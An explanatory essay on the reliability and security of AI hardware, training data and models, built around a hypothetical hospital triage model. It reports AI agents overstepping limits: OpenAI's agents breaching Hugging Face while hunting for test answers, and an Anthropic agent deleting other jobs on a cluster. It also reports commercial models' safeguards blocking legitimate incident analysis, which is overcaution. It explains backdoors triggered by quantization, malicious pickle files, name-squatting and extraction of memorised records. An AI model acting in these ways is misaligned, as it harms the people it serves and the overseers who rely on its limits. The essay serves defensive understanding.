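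Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from industry partners. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Most of the evidence, though it sounds strong, consists of records that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic also competes with the three companies it accuses, and its post uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. Just Security reports that OpenAI, another competitor, told a committee of the US House of Representatives about similar conduct by DeepSeek, which adds some support.

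RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes, although the defences against it are quite different. Storing the weights in isolation does not stop people who are allowed to query the model from imitating it. Anthropic shortens and paraphrases the reasoning that its models display, because a rival learns most from that. The blogger reports that Anthropic tested this by training models on the altered transcripts, and found clearly smaller gains in coding and hacking skills but mixed results in biology. Anthropic also expects that each obstacle to distillation will make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

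### Files that run code and weights that change

Bandwidth limits hinder a thief, who must move most of a terabyte to steal a model, but they don't hinder an attacker who wants to alter its weights. Changing one weight takes only two bytes, and in the Rowhammer experiments a single changed bit ruined ResNet50. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper, therefore calls for standards for integrity alongside those for confidentiality, with three levels of protection modelled on RAND's.

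An attacker can also use a model file to attack the computer that opens it. Many developers store models in Python's pickle format, which can include instructions for rebuilding the model. The loading program carries out those instructions, so an attacker can add one that installs malware before the model processes any data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. Researchers were still finding such files there a year after the 2024 discovery. These counts include only detected files. Formats such as safetensors, which hold numbers and a description of their layout, avoid this danger but don't prevent an attacker from changing the numbers.

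Attackers can distribute malicious files under names that users trust. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to the public index of Python software. A genuine component of PyTorch, a popular framework for training models, had the same name in a different index. The installation program gave priority to the public index, so it downloaded the fake, which collected user names and private files and sent them to the attackers. A similar trick can work with models if an attacker opens an account whose name differs by one letter from a well-known developer's.

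Weights can also change for legitimate reasons after testing. Developers often round them to save memory, and Smith and Ingram cite studies in which attackers prepared a model so that rounding triggered harmful behaviour. Suppose three weights in the triage model respond to the word "marzipan", with values of 1.4, 1.4 and −2.8. They add up to zero, so the word has no effect. Rounded to whole numbers, they become 1, 1 and −3, which add up to −1, and every patient who mentions marzipan loses a point. A hospital that tested only the full version before installing the rounded one would miss this change.

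### What a signature proves

The hashes that protect lists of pictures can also protect model files, because a program computes each hash from all the bits of a file. A simple sum would be a poor hash, because different weights can have the same sum. For example, 12, 7 and 30 add up to 49, and so do 13, 6 and 30. SHA-256, a common hash, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, and changing one weight typically changes about half of those 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, and trial and error would take more than 10⁵⁷ years at a trillion attempts a second.

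A hash on the download page is still weak protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash as well. Signing closes that gap, using the same kind of key pair as remote attestation:

1. The developer computes the hash of every file that belongs to the model, including settings and any code, and writes the hashes into a list.
2. The developer signs the list with a secret key, which should be on a different machine from the files.
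3. The developer publishes the files, the list and the signature.
4. The hospital obtains the matching public key from a source it trusts, and not from the page that offers the download.
5. The hospital uses the public key to check the signature on the list.
6. The hospital computes the hashes of the files it received and compares them with the list.
7. If everything matches, the hospital loads the model.

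A valid signature proves that the files are bit-for-bit identical to those the holder of the secret key signed. Checking the signature reveals any later change, whether caused by an attacker or a failing disk.

A valid signature does not prove that the model is safe. A developer can sign a model with a backdoor it never noticed, a pickle file with malware inside, or a model that ranks women with heart attacks too low. Anyone who steals the secret key can make valid signatures. The owner of a look-alike account can also sign files with its own key, which is why step 4 matters. An old version with a known flaw still passes because its bits have not changed.

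The signature also covers only the file on the disk. The hospital needs a new signature after rounding the weights, and a check at loading time can't detect a bit that flips in memory an hour later. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a running model's answers come from a particular set of weights. As part of that work, the company began signing the tokens that pass between its systems, which has caught one very rare, harmless fault.

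### Withdrawn, lost and earlier versions

A user who reaches a model over the internet depends on its provider to keep it available. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. A hospital that had moved its triage to that model would have had to return to its paper system, even though its hardware and data were sound and nobody had stolen or altered anything.

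Users can go back to an earlier version of a model on their own only if they have a copy of the file. OpenAI could reverse its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but its customers could not have done so themselves. If a provider retires a version, its customers have to move to another model and repeat their tests on it. A hospital that holds its own copy of the earlier version can go back at any time if it also kept the settings and the software that loads the file.

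Smith and Ingram describe how Keras, another framework, added a safe mode that blocks hidden code but still loads models from earlier versions in the old, unsafe way. An attacker can bypass this protection just by labeling a malicious file as an old one. A hospital that keeps earlier versions should therefore keep a list of those it must no longer use.

Weights can also be lost by accident. The blogger's commentary describes an AI agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster, apparently while trying to delete only its own. Staff can rerun a deleted job, but they can't recover deleted weights without a copy. Extra copies reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft. Suppose each copy has an independent 5 percent chance of loss in a year and a 1 percent chance of theft. With three copies, the chance of losing them all is about 0.01 percent, but the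 chance that at least one is stolen is about 3 percent. To protect secrecy, RAND's SL5 rules out any way to recover a lost key, so losing the key to encrypted weights means losing the weights.

Signed hashes make it easier to recover from tampering with a finished model than from corruption during training, because engineers can check each stored copy against the signed hashes and restore the model from one that matches.

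### The dispute over open weights

Publishing the weights ends their confidentiality for good and nearly guarantees their availability. Anyone can keep any version, and neither the developer nor a government can recall every copy. RAND points out that guarding particular copies no longer has any value. Integrity still matters, probably more than before, because users download the model from many places.

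The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can reverse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards in open models as relatively easy to remove, and further training is one way to remove them. A developer who publishes a model should therefore assume that some users will have a version that refuses nothing. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability or a backdoor, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

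The argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can then inspect the model. With the weights, a researcher can compute gradients, search for backdoor triggers, retrain the model to see whether a backdoor survives, and repeat someone else's test on the same version. A researcher who can only send questions sees only the answers, and the provider may change the model between tests. Some of the evidence on poisoning came from Pythia, whose weights are public. Inspection can still miss a well-hidden backdoor, and attackers can inspect the weights too, for example to find the few bits that would ruin the model if flipped.

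*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but wanted the government to be able to monitor the risks and act on them. According to the paper, Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed models at the frontier, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones. These positions fit the companies' businesses fairly well, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models and NVIDIA sells chips for running models. The 2024 finding is hard to apply to models such as Mythos, which the Future of Life Institute says found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

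The benefit of keeping a model closed depends on how capable the open models are. The blogger objects that Mythos 5 is available only by invitation while open models he considers equally capable, such as GLM 5.3, circulate freely. He offers no test results to support this opinion. If he is right, keeping Mythos 5 closed protects little, but if open models are a year behind, it gives software companies a year to fix the flaws.

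*Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks for a middle way and urges developers of open models to build safeguards into the models themselves, but concedes that the methods are at an early stage. Developers could also let chosen outsiders inspect a model without publishing it. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and to proposing, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support their access and protect their independence. Such inspection keeps the weights secret, but far fewer people can look for faults, and without outside rules the developer can choose who they are. It would suit the hospital better than publishing the triage model, which could expose any patient records the model had memorised. Doctors from another hospital could instead test it on the hospital's own server.

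## How far the three kinds of failure are separate

The basic reason to assess hardware, training data and trained models separately is that testing one reveals little about the others. If doctors from another hospital test the triage model and find nothing wrong, they still know little about whether an accelerator in the server will start to multiply wrongly next month, or whether someone has planted false records in the data that the next model will learn from. Separate assessment works well for simple faults, but some faults spread from one part to another, and one event can damage several parts at once.

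### The argument for separate assessment

The argument has three premises:

1. Each part has faults that begin wholly inside it. A worn circuit multiplies wrongly whatever the numbers mean. A clerk's 30 for a 3 makes a record false before any computer reads it. The ambulance model learned from true records on working chips and still underrated gravely ill people who walked in.
2. Evidence that one part is sound is not evidence that another is. A chip can pass every factory test and then train a model on poisoned web pages, and a flawless set of records doesn't stop a memory cell from flipping.
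3. The repairs differ. The hospital replaces a bad chip, cleans bad records and retrains, or withdraws a bad version of the model. If it spends a month retraining because of a faulty memory cell in the server, the new weights may end up in the same cell.

If all three are true, a single grade for the whole system is little help to the person who has to fix it. The grade also doesn't show which safeguards are worth paying for, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates.

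Engineers often protect against hardware faults by running the same calculation on several machines and accepting the answer that most of them give. Suppose each machine has a 1 percent chance of returning a wrong score because of its hardware, and the machines fail independently. With three machines, the vote fails if two or all three are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

That is about 0.03 percent, a 34th of the original risk. (It counts every case with two wrong machines as a failure, although two different wrong answers would at least reveal that something was amiss.)

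Suppose the model gives the wrong score for 5 percent of patients. All three machines run the same weights, so they return the same wrong score for those patients and the vote is unanimous. The chance of a model failure stays at 5 percent however many machines are added.

Taking the majority answer from three different models can correct one model's mistakes. If each model was wrong for 5 percent of patients, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong for only 0.7 percent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes this kind of diversity among the ways to place less trust in any one AI component. But developers train their models on largely the same web text, so a gap in that text can make all three models wrong about the same patient.

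Machines can also fail together. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several machines, as when a cooling breakdown overheats every server in a room. Suppose a tenth of the hardware failures in the example come from such events. Then 0.1 percent of scores are wrong on all three machines at once, and the remaining failures add about 0.02 percent after voting. The total of roughly 0.12 percent is four times the earlier figure, and adding more machines in the same room would not bring it below 0.1 percent.

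### A chip fault that ends up in the weights

A hardware fault during training can still affect the model after the hardware is no longer in use. The experiments with silent corruption suggest that the effects of rare errors usually fade, but the effects of a lasting fault can become part of what the model learns.

In the toy model with one weight, a patient with x = 2 should score 3, so the correct weight is 1.5. If a damaged circuit in the accelerator doubles every product, training stops changing the weight when 2 × w × 2 = 3, because the computed score then matches the label. The weight settles at 0.75. On the damaged accelerator, the model gives the patient the correct score of 3. After an engineer finds the fault and replaces the chip, the next patient with x = 2 scores 1.5.

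The first premise still holds, because the fault began wholly in the hardware. But faults and repairs do not match neatly, because replacing the chip was the right repair for the hardware and yet made the patient's score worse. The hospital also has to retrain the model from a checkpoint saved before the fault began.

Someone who examines only the finished model also cannot tell what went wrong. If the chip had been sound and the clerks had halved every label, training would have moved the score for x = 2 towards 1.5, and the weight would still have settled at 0.75. To tell a chip fault from wrong labels, the hospital needs a log of which machine ran which training steps and a copy of the records as they were at the time.

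### Poor answers from a sound model

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of poor answers, and many took them for signs of a worse model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blamed bugs in the systems that run the models. InfoQ (2025) describes three, which overlapped in time:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of text. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
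- A wrong setting on TPU servers caused errors while the models were generating tokens. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for a chip, mistranslated one operation for TPUs. This affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The mistranslated operation is called approximate top-k. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program around it usually picks from only the k most probable ones. The approximate version saves time by searching for those k tokens less thoroughly. If it returns the wrong tokens, the answer is worse even though the model's probabilities were right.

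The routing error was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 requests, and 1 percent of all requests go to the wrong server. If the errors fall at random, about 180 people get at least one bad answer, and most of them dismiss it. If the errors stick, ten people get 20 bad answers each and everyone else gets none. The average error rate is the same, but those ten will report a broken model while the others see nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, the three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

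The weights and the training data were sound, and the chips may have correctly carried out the instructions they received. The fault was in the software between the parts. The case supports the second premise, because the same weights would have passed a test on a correctly configured server. It also shows that complaints give engineers little help in locating a fault, since users see only the output of the whole system.

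Running the same weights on several platforms helps to show whether a fault lies in the weights or the platform. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on NVIDIA and Google hardware. If the same questions get clearly worse answers on only one platform, that platform is probably the cause. If the answers are equally bad everywhere, the weights are a more likely cause. Software faults around a model can also be dangerous. Khlaaf cites a case in which a NaN error caused uncontrolled acceleration.

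### Harmless-looking data and leaking models

Whether training data is sound can depend on the model that learns from it. The clearest example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then have it write something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences like "845, 778, 982". They train a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, and shows it not only when someone asks for its favourite animal, although the training data never mentions cats.

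Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also in an open Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Another group found it in a Gemma model with 4 billion.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how numbers could carry such a trait. The weight a is the strength of the model's preference for cats, and a + b is the next number it outputs. A teacher and a student both start with each weight at 1, so each has a cat preference of 1 and outputs 2. Training the teacher to prefer cats more raises its a to 2, so it outputs 3. The student then learns to output 3 as well. The gradient is the same for both of its weights, so each rises to 1.5. The student's preference for cats has therefore risen from 1 to 1.5, although it trained only on a number. If the student's output had depended on other weights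 instead, a would not have changed.

An auditor could read every line of such a data set and find nothing false, private or dangerous. A record of which model wrote the data would be more useful. However, the effect may occur only under narrow conditions. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, developers who adjust all the weights may face less risk. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so this explanation is hard to test on the models where the effect was most reliable.

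A trained model can also expose its training data through memorisation. A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it word for word, and anyone who can query such a model may be able to extract part of its training data without access to the files.

Suppose the triage model has memorised a patient's address, which is 12 tokens long. A stranger types the patient's name, and the model picks each correct next token with probability 0.9. The model then gives the whole address correctly with probability 0.9¹², or 28 percent. If the stranger asks ten times, the chance of getting the correct address at least once is 96 percent, and it will probably recur more often than any incorrect version.

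When a model reproduces a longer passage exactly, that is good evidence of where the text came from. A model that has memorised a 50-token passage, and has a 99 percent chance of getting each token right, reproduces the whole passage 61 percent of the time. If it were guessing, with a 30 percent chance per token, the probability would be less than one in 10²⁵. OpenAI relied on this kind of evidence when it audited SWE-bench Verified, but that test consists of public programming problems, and the rate for private medical records could be very different.

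Encrypting the patient files doesn't fully protect the records, because the model's weights may also contain part of their content. To stop the model from revealing a record it has learned, the hospital has to retrain it without that record or block answers that contain it, and a paraphrase may still get past the block.

### One error rate, two models

It is also hard to judge whether hardware is sound without knowing what runs on it. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. A language model, the planner, divides a task such as obtaining an iron sword into subtasks. A smaller model, the controller, then chooses each movement, often for hundreds of steps per subtask. The team was interested in battery-powered robots. Lowering a chip's voltage saves power, but its circuits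 may then be too slow to finish a calculation in time, and some bits come out wrong.

Xie and colleagues simulated such errors by flipping random bits in the results of matrix multiplications, repeating every trial at least 100 times. The planner's success rate fell sharply when about one bit in 50 million was wrong. The controller's success rate fell noticeably only when about one bit in 10,000 was wrong, an error rate 5,000 times as high.

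Part of the difference comes from how the agent uses the two models. The planner runs once and its plan governs many steps, so a single bad instruction can keep the agent doing useless work for a long time. The controller runs at every step, so it can correct its last mistake, and often more than one movement is acceptable.

The rest comes from the values inside the models. Large language models produce a few values far bigger than the others, and they repeatedly rescale each layer's values by their average size or spread. In one example, a single error in the planner raised the mean used for rescaling from 5.36 to 9.93, which distorts every value in the layer. In the controller, whose values are more even, an error raised the corresponding spread only from 7.05 to 7.21.

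Even the controller's tolerance for errors depended on the task. An error while the agent was looking for trees took it slightly off course, but errors while it was chopping one down could ruin the whole sequence of blows.

A chip that gets one bit in a million wrong would therefore work well for the controller but make the planner useless. A hardware report can give the error rate, but someone who knows the model and the task has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

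The model can also change what the hardware may get away with. Xie and colleagues multiplied the planner's weights by a fixed table of numbers that spreads large values over their neighbours. For two values, the table is

(1/√2) × [1 1; 1 −1]

It turns the pair (10, 0) into about (7.07, 7.07), which keeps the sum of the squares at 100. The next layer's weights undo the change, so the planner gives the same answers as before on a sound chip but withstands errors better. Two models can therefore give the same answers in every test on sound hardware and still behave differently on a failing chip. The exact thresholds come from simulations of random bit flips, which only loosely resemble real faults.

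### One store for models and data

In the cases so far, a fault spreads from one part to another. A shared supplier can also expose several parts to the same event. For example, many developers get both models and data sets from Hugging Face.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through a data set. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the malicious data set exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which let the agents run their own code on one of the company's machines. From there they collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9 to 13 July. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

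Hugging Face reported on 16 July that the intruders had accessed a limited number of internal data sets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, public data sets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and it had checked that its published software packages were clean. It was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers' data. *SEC536*, a course page from the security training institute SANS, relays the later finding that the intruders took no user data and adds that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

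Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the company also found no unauthorised change to its code and, on the machines it examined, no sign that anyone had written to a database. He points out that the intruders may have been able to send out an altered package even if none went out.

It is also unclear how much the company's defences contributed to the good outcome. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that an agent sending a destructive command to the cloud systems always used a setting that only simulates the action. An intruder with the same access and worse intentions might not have used that setting.

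Suppose the hospital downloads a language model from such a store, along with the public test it uses to check the model. The hospital estimates a one in 1,000 chance that someone alters the model in a given year, and the same chance for the test. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. But if half of the risk to each comes from a breach that reaches both, the chance of both is about one in 2,000, or 500 times as high. The altered test could then pass the altered model.

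*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites a civil aviation rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. To follow it, the hospital could write its own test questions and keep them on its own server, and get the key for checking the model's signature directly from the developer. Both measures cost little. Finding a second source for the model itself would be harder, since many developers publish in only one place.

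### The objection from system safety

Some safety engineers think it is a mistake to start by dividing a system into parts, because harm often arises from how the parts interact with each other and with people, even when every part works correctly. These engineers follow Nancy Leveson, who developed a method of finding hazards called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

The triage model might leave the score blank when it can't make sense of a complaint, and the program that displays the queue might sort patients by score and put blanks last. Both would be working exactly as their respective designers specified, but a patient too confused to explain what is wrong would wait longest. The chips, the records and the model would all pass their separate assessments.

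During its investigation, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse the record of more than 17,000 attacker events. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked many of the requests because the record was full of genuine attack commands. The safeguards worked as intended, but they hindered the people repairing the damage. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines.

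Khlaaf aims the objection at failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list each part, the ways it can break and what would follow. She argues that this method suits hardware, which has random faults, but misses failures that emerge only in the system as a whole. It suits trained models especially poorly, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Khlaaf would first describe where the system will be used and by whom, then look for possible harms within those limits. By this reasoning, nobody can judge a model "safe" in general.

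Evidence from aviation partly supports the objection. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US aviation authority certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. They add that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its requirements. The faults have been in the requirements themselves, as in the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor.

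The reply is that AI parts lack the extreme reliability of aircraft parts. Builders of critical systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, while the imagined triage model fails on one patient in 20. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that interactions cause many of the worst failures, but they concentrate on component failure because they judge current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of it. They also expect software to meet ordinary quality standards before anyone considers its place in a system, just as the metal in an aircraft must be sound whichever part it is used for.

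Despite the objection, separate assessment is still useful for finding and repairing faults. It is a poor way to decide whether a system is safe, because its three premises do not cover the queue program, the nurses or the patients. The hospital should therefore start with what could hurt a patient at the desk, then work back to what it needs from the chips, the records and the model. If it had done so, it would probably have asked early on what happens to a blank score.

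### Tracing a sudden jump in the training loss

The separation is most useful when something has just gone wrong and nobody knows where. Suppose the hospital is training a new model, and the loss has been falling for days when it suddenly becomes several times larger. The engineers can change one part at a time and see whether the jump comes back:

1. Stop the run and save the evidence: the checkpoints, the order of the batches, the random numbers in use, the list of machines and their error logs. Check whether anyone has just changed the software or a setting.
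2. Load the last checkpoint from before the jump, and repeat the same batches on the same machines. If the loss stays normal, suspect a transient hardware fault, or an intermittent one that has gone quiet.
3. If the jump returns, repeat the same batches on different machines. If the loss now stays normal, the first group of machines probably contains a lasting fault, and halving the group again and again should find it.
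4. If the jump still returns, keep the new machines and use other batches. If the loss stays normal, read the records in the batch that came just before the jump. Look for mistyped labels, garbled text and unusual patterns that many records share.
5. If those records are true and readable, the training procedure may be unable to cope with them. Repeat the batch with a smaller step size, η.
6. If the jump returns on new machines and with new batches, suspect the software, the settings or damage already in the weights. Repeat the test from older checkpoints, and with an earlier version of the software.
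7. Repair the fault, go back to a checkpoint from before the damage began, and compare the first few hundred steps on two separate groups of machines before letting the run continue.

Small differences between the machines don't matter, because rounding alone can cause them. The engineers are looking for a jump about as large as the original one.

Steps 4 and 5 guard against the easy mistake of blaming a correct record when the learning rate is too high. Suppose the toy model is nearly trained, with a weight of 1.4. For an ordinary patient with x = 2, it predicts 2.8 instead of 3, a squared error of 0.04. It then trains on a correct record with x = 10 and a score of 15, the first of its kind. With η = 0.05, the weight moves to 2.4, and the squared error for the ordinary patient rises to 3.24, which is 81 times as large. If the engineers leave the record out, the jump disappears, so they may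 conclude that the record is bad. With η = 0.005, the same record moves the weight to exactly 1.5, which gives the correct score for both patients.

An attacker can make the procedure misleading by planting records that look ordinary and cause no jump in the scores. Accidental faults can also stay hidden, and a jump shows only when the damage became visible, which may be long after it began. Running the same set of old patient records through each saved checkpoint, on a machine the engineers trust, may show when the scores started to drift.

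## Combining the three into a measure of resilience

The hospital's director may want one number for the whole triage system, to compare with last year's or a rival product's. The number can measure how far performance falls in a disturbance and how quickly it recovers, or the chance of getting through a year without a serious failure. Either measure needs information from all three parts, but can hide which part most needs attention.

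### Resilience as a curve

Let P(t) be the system's performance at time t, as a percentage of normal. For the triage desk, it could be the share of patients who get a correct score within five minutes. The simplest resilience score for a period of length T is the area under the curve, divided by the area under a curve that stays at 100:

R = (1 / (100 × T)) × ∫ P(t) dt, with t running from 0 to T

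Suppose performance drops from 100 to 60 for six hours and then rises back to 100 in a straight line over four hours. The loss is 40 × 6 = 240 units in the first six hours and 40 × 4 / 2 = 80 units during the recovery. A full day at 100 totals 2,400 units, so the score is 2,080 / 2,400, or about 0.87.

The score depends on the chosen period. Over a week, the same event gives 0.98, and over the ten hours it lasted, 0.68. Very different days can also get the same score. If the hospital needs a performance of at least 80 to keep patients safe, these three days are not equally bad:

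| What happens | Score for the day | Hours below 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 for six hours, then four hours of steady recovery | 0.87 | 8 |
| 0 for 3.2 hours, then normal at once | 0.87 | 3.2 |
| 86.7 all day | 0.87 | 0 |

Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, describe the curve with four numbers instead of one. They set a minimum acceptable performance. Failure begins at time t₁, when performance drops below the minimum, repair starts at t₂, and performance reaches the minimum again at t₃. With a minimum of 90, the example gives these values:

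| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure duration | t₃ − t₁ | 9 hours |
| Recovery efficiency | (t₃ − t₂) / (t₃ − t₁) | 0.33 |
| Performance retention | average performance from t₁ to t₃ | 65 |
| Restoration rate | performance just after t₃ relative to performance just before t₁ | 0.95, comparing one hour with one hour |

Zeng and colleagues count a higher recovery efficiency as better. Recovery efficiency rises when a team starts the repair soon, but also when the repair is slow. If the climb back to 100 took eight hours instead of four, the failure would last 12 hours and recovery efficiency would rise from 0.33 to 0.5. The failure duration should therefore always appear next to recovery efficiency.

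Drawing the curve is the harder problem, because the hospital can see at once that scores are late but learns that they are wrong only after doctors have examined the patients. If false records have corrupted the model, the control-room screen may show 100 for weeks while the true value is 85.

### Why recovery time depends on the part

Recovery time is the time it takes to notice a failure, find its cause and repair it. The figures in this table are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic.

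| Failure | Notice | Find the cause | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accelerator dies | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 5 minutes, by switching to a spare | 10 minutes |
| A new version of the model is bad | 2 days | 3 hours | 1 hour, by restoring the earlier version | 52 hours |
| The training records are false | 30 days | 5 days | 10 days, to clean the records, retrain and test | 45 days |

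Hardware recovers quickly because any sound accelerator can replace a broken one. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) describes factories that keep a second controller on hot standby, already running and able to take over if the main one fails. An earlier version of the model can also serve as a spare if the hospital kept the file, so most of the delay comes before the repair, as it did with OpenAI's sycophantic update. The records have no spare, and restoring an earlier model doesn't help if that model learned from the same false records.

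Suppose accelerators fail 12 times a year, the hospital deploys a bad version once in 20 years, and false records corrupt the model once in ten years. The average disturbance is then 2 hours a year from accelerators, 2.6 hours from bad versions and 108 hours from false records. The hospital will therefore spend its money on hardware if it counts failures, but on data if it counts hours of disturbance.

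Some hardware failures are also slow to repair, because after silent corruption during training the hospital must replace the chip and retrain the model.

### Rules for combining the parts

Now suppose that the chance of getting through a year without a serious failure is 0.99 for the hardware, 0.90 for the training data and 0.95 for the model. (These figures are invented too.) Any serious failure in one part is a serious failure for the hospital. Four rules for combining the figures give different answers:

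| Rule | Result | What it assumes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.947 | a strong part makes up for a weak one | a part that is sure to fail |
| Weakest part | 0.90 | hardware and model fail only in years when the data fails too | any change in the stronger parts |
| Product | 0.846 | the parts fail independently | shared causes |
| Bounds | 0.84 to 0.90 | only that the three figures are right | where in the range the truth lies |

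Over 100 such years, the hardware would fail in one, the data in ten and the model in five. If no two failures fall in the same year, 16 years have a failure and 84 do not. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the hardware and model fail only in years when the data also fails, so ten years have a failure and 90 do not. If the failures are independent, the chance of a year without failure is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.846, which is between the 0.84 and 0.90 of the other two cases.

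The average of 0.947 lies outside the range, so it can't be the chance of a good year under any assumption. The average is more misleading when the parts are less reliable. If the hardware were certain to fail, the average would still be 0.62, although the hospital would have no chance of a good year. An average can summarise how much work a team has done on each part, but it is the wrong measure for a system that needs all its parts to work.

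The weakest-part rule is useful for deciding where to start, but it is a poor way to track progress because raising the model's score from 0.91 to 0.99 would leave the result at 0.90.

Engineers usually combine such measures by multiplying them, but this assumes independence, and that assumption is often false. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) advises against multiplying the reliabilities of several AI agents unless evidence supports independence, and recommends bounds that allow for dependence. It cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

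Assuming independence makes little difference for the hospital, though, because it needs all three parts and rare failures seldom coincide by chance. The product is within a percentage point of the lower bound. Shared causes would even improve the result, since more failures would fall in the same year. The same assumption is dangerous for backups. If the hospital had three complete triage systems with these chances and needed only one, the probability of all three failing in the same year would be one in 20,000 if the failures were independent, but could be as high as one in 100 if they shared causes.

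Counting the same event twice is a more likely mistake. Suppose that in three of the 100 years false records ruin the model, and the hospital enters this as both a data failure and a model failure. Even if no other failures coincide, there are only 13 bad years, and the right answer is 0.87. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), an assurance scheme for AI that controls physical equipment, deals with this by assigning each finding to one primary layer of the system out of seven, or to a separate "cross-layer" category if it doesn't belong to any one layer. With such a rule, the hospital would enter the three events under data and count only two years for the model.

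Uncertainty in the inputs usually affects the result more than the choice of rule does. To show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of a serious hardware failure is below 1 percent, the hospital would need about 300 years without one. Ten years without a failure would only show that the chance is below about 26 percent, though the hospital could pool records with others that use the same equipment. If the true figure for data is between 0.80 and 0.95, the product is between 0.75 and 0.89, a wider range than the bounds for unknown dependence.

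### A testbed with faults in every part

Zeng and colleagues tried to study failures in every part of one system under controlled conditions. Their testbed imitated a factory that prints electronic circuits by spraying fine droplets of ink. A model used measurements from the printer, such as gas flow and vibration, to predict whether the circuit would meet its specification. Five small computers near the machines and one cloud server computed the predictions.

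They introduced seven hazards in three layers:

- In the data, they made sensors fail, added noise, shifted the inputs away from the training data, and made defective circuits rarer.
- In the AI pipeline, which prepares the data and runs the model, they forced up to two of three pipelines to give the same answer for every circuit in a batch and to take twice as long.
- In the physical layer, they switched off up to two of the five small computers, or flooded their connections with traffic as an attacker might.

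Noise had two levels and the other six hazards had three each, including the hazard's absence, so testing every combination gives 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 scenarios. This design can show whether two hazards together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, which testing the hardware, data and model one at a time could not show.

In practice, the physical hazards were too destructive to compare with the others. *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System* (Wang, Jin and Kang, 2025) found that any failure of a computer or connection in the testbed brought the whole AI system down. The paper excluded those two hazards from its analysis, leaving 162 of the 1,458 combinations. Averaging the three layers would have been badly misleading here, because good data and a good model were useless once a computer had failed. The result also suggests that the testbed had no working equivalent of the factories'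 standby controllers. With one, the physical hazards might have been the least serious.

For the remaining hazards, Wang and colleagues predicted how long the model took to answer and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms. Ordinary regression is the usual way to estimate the effect of each hazard, but a few extreme results can pull its estimates far off. Their method gives such results less weight, and it predicted both outcomes better than two established methods. Giving extreme results less weight is sensible when they are noise, but it is risky in a measure of resilience because they may be the disasters that the hospital most wants to know about.

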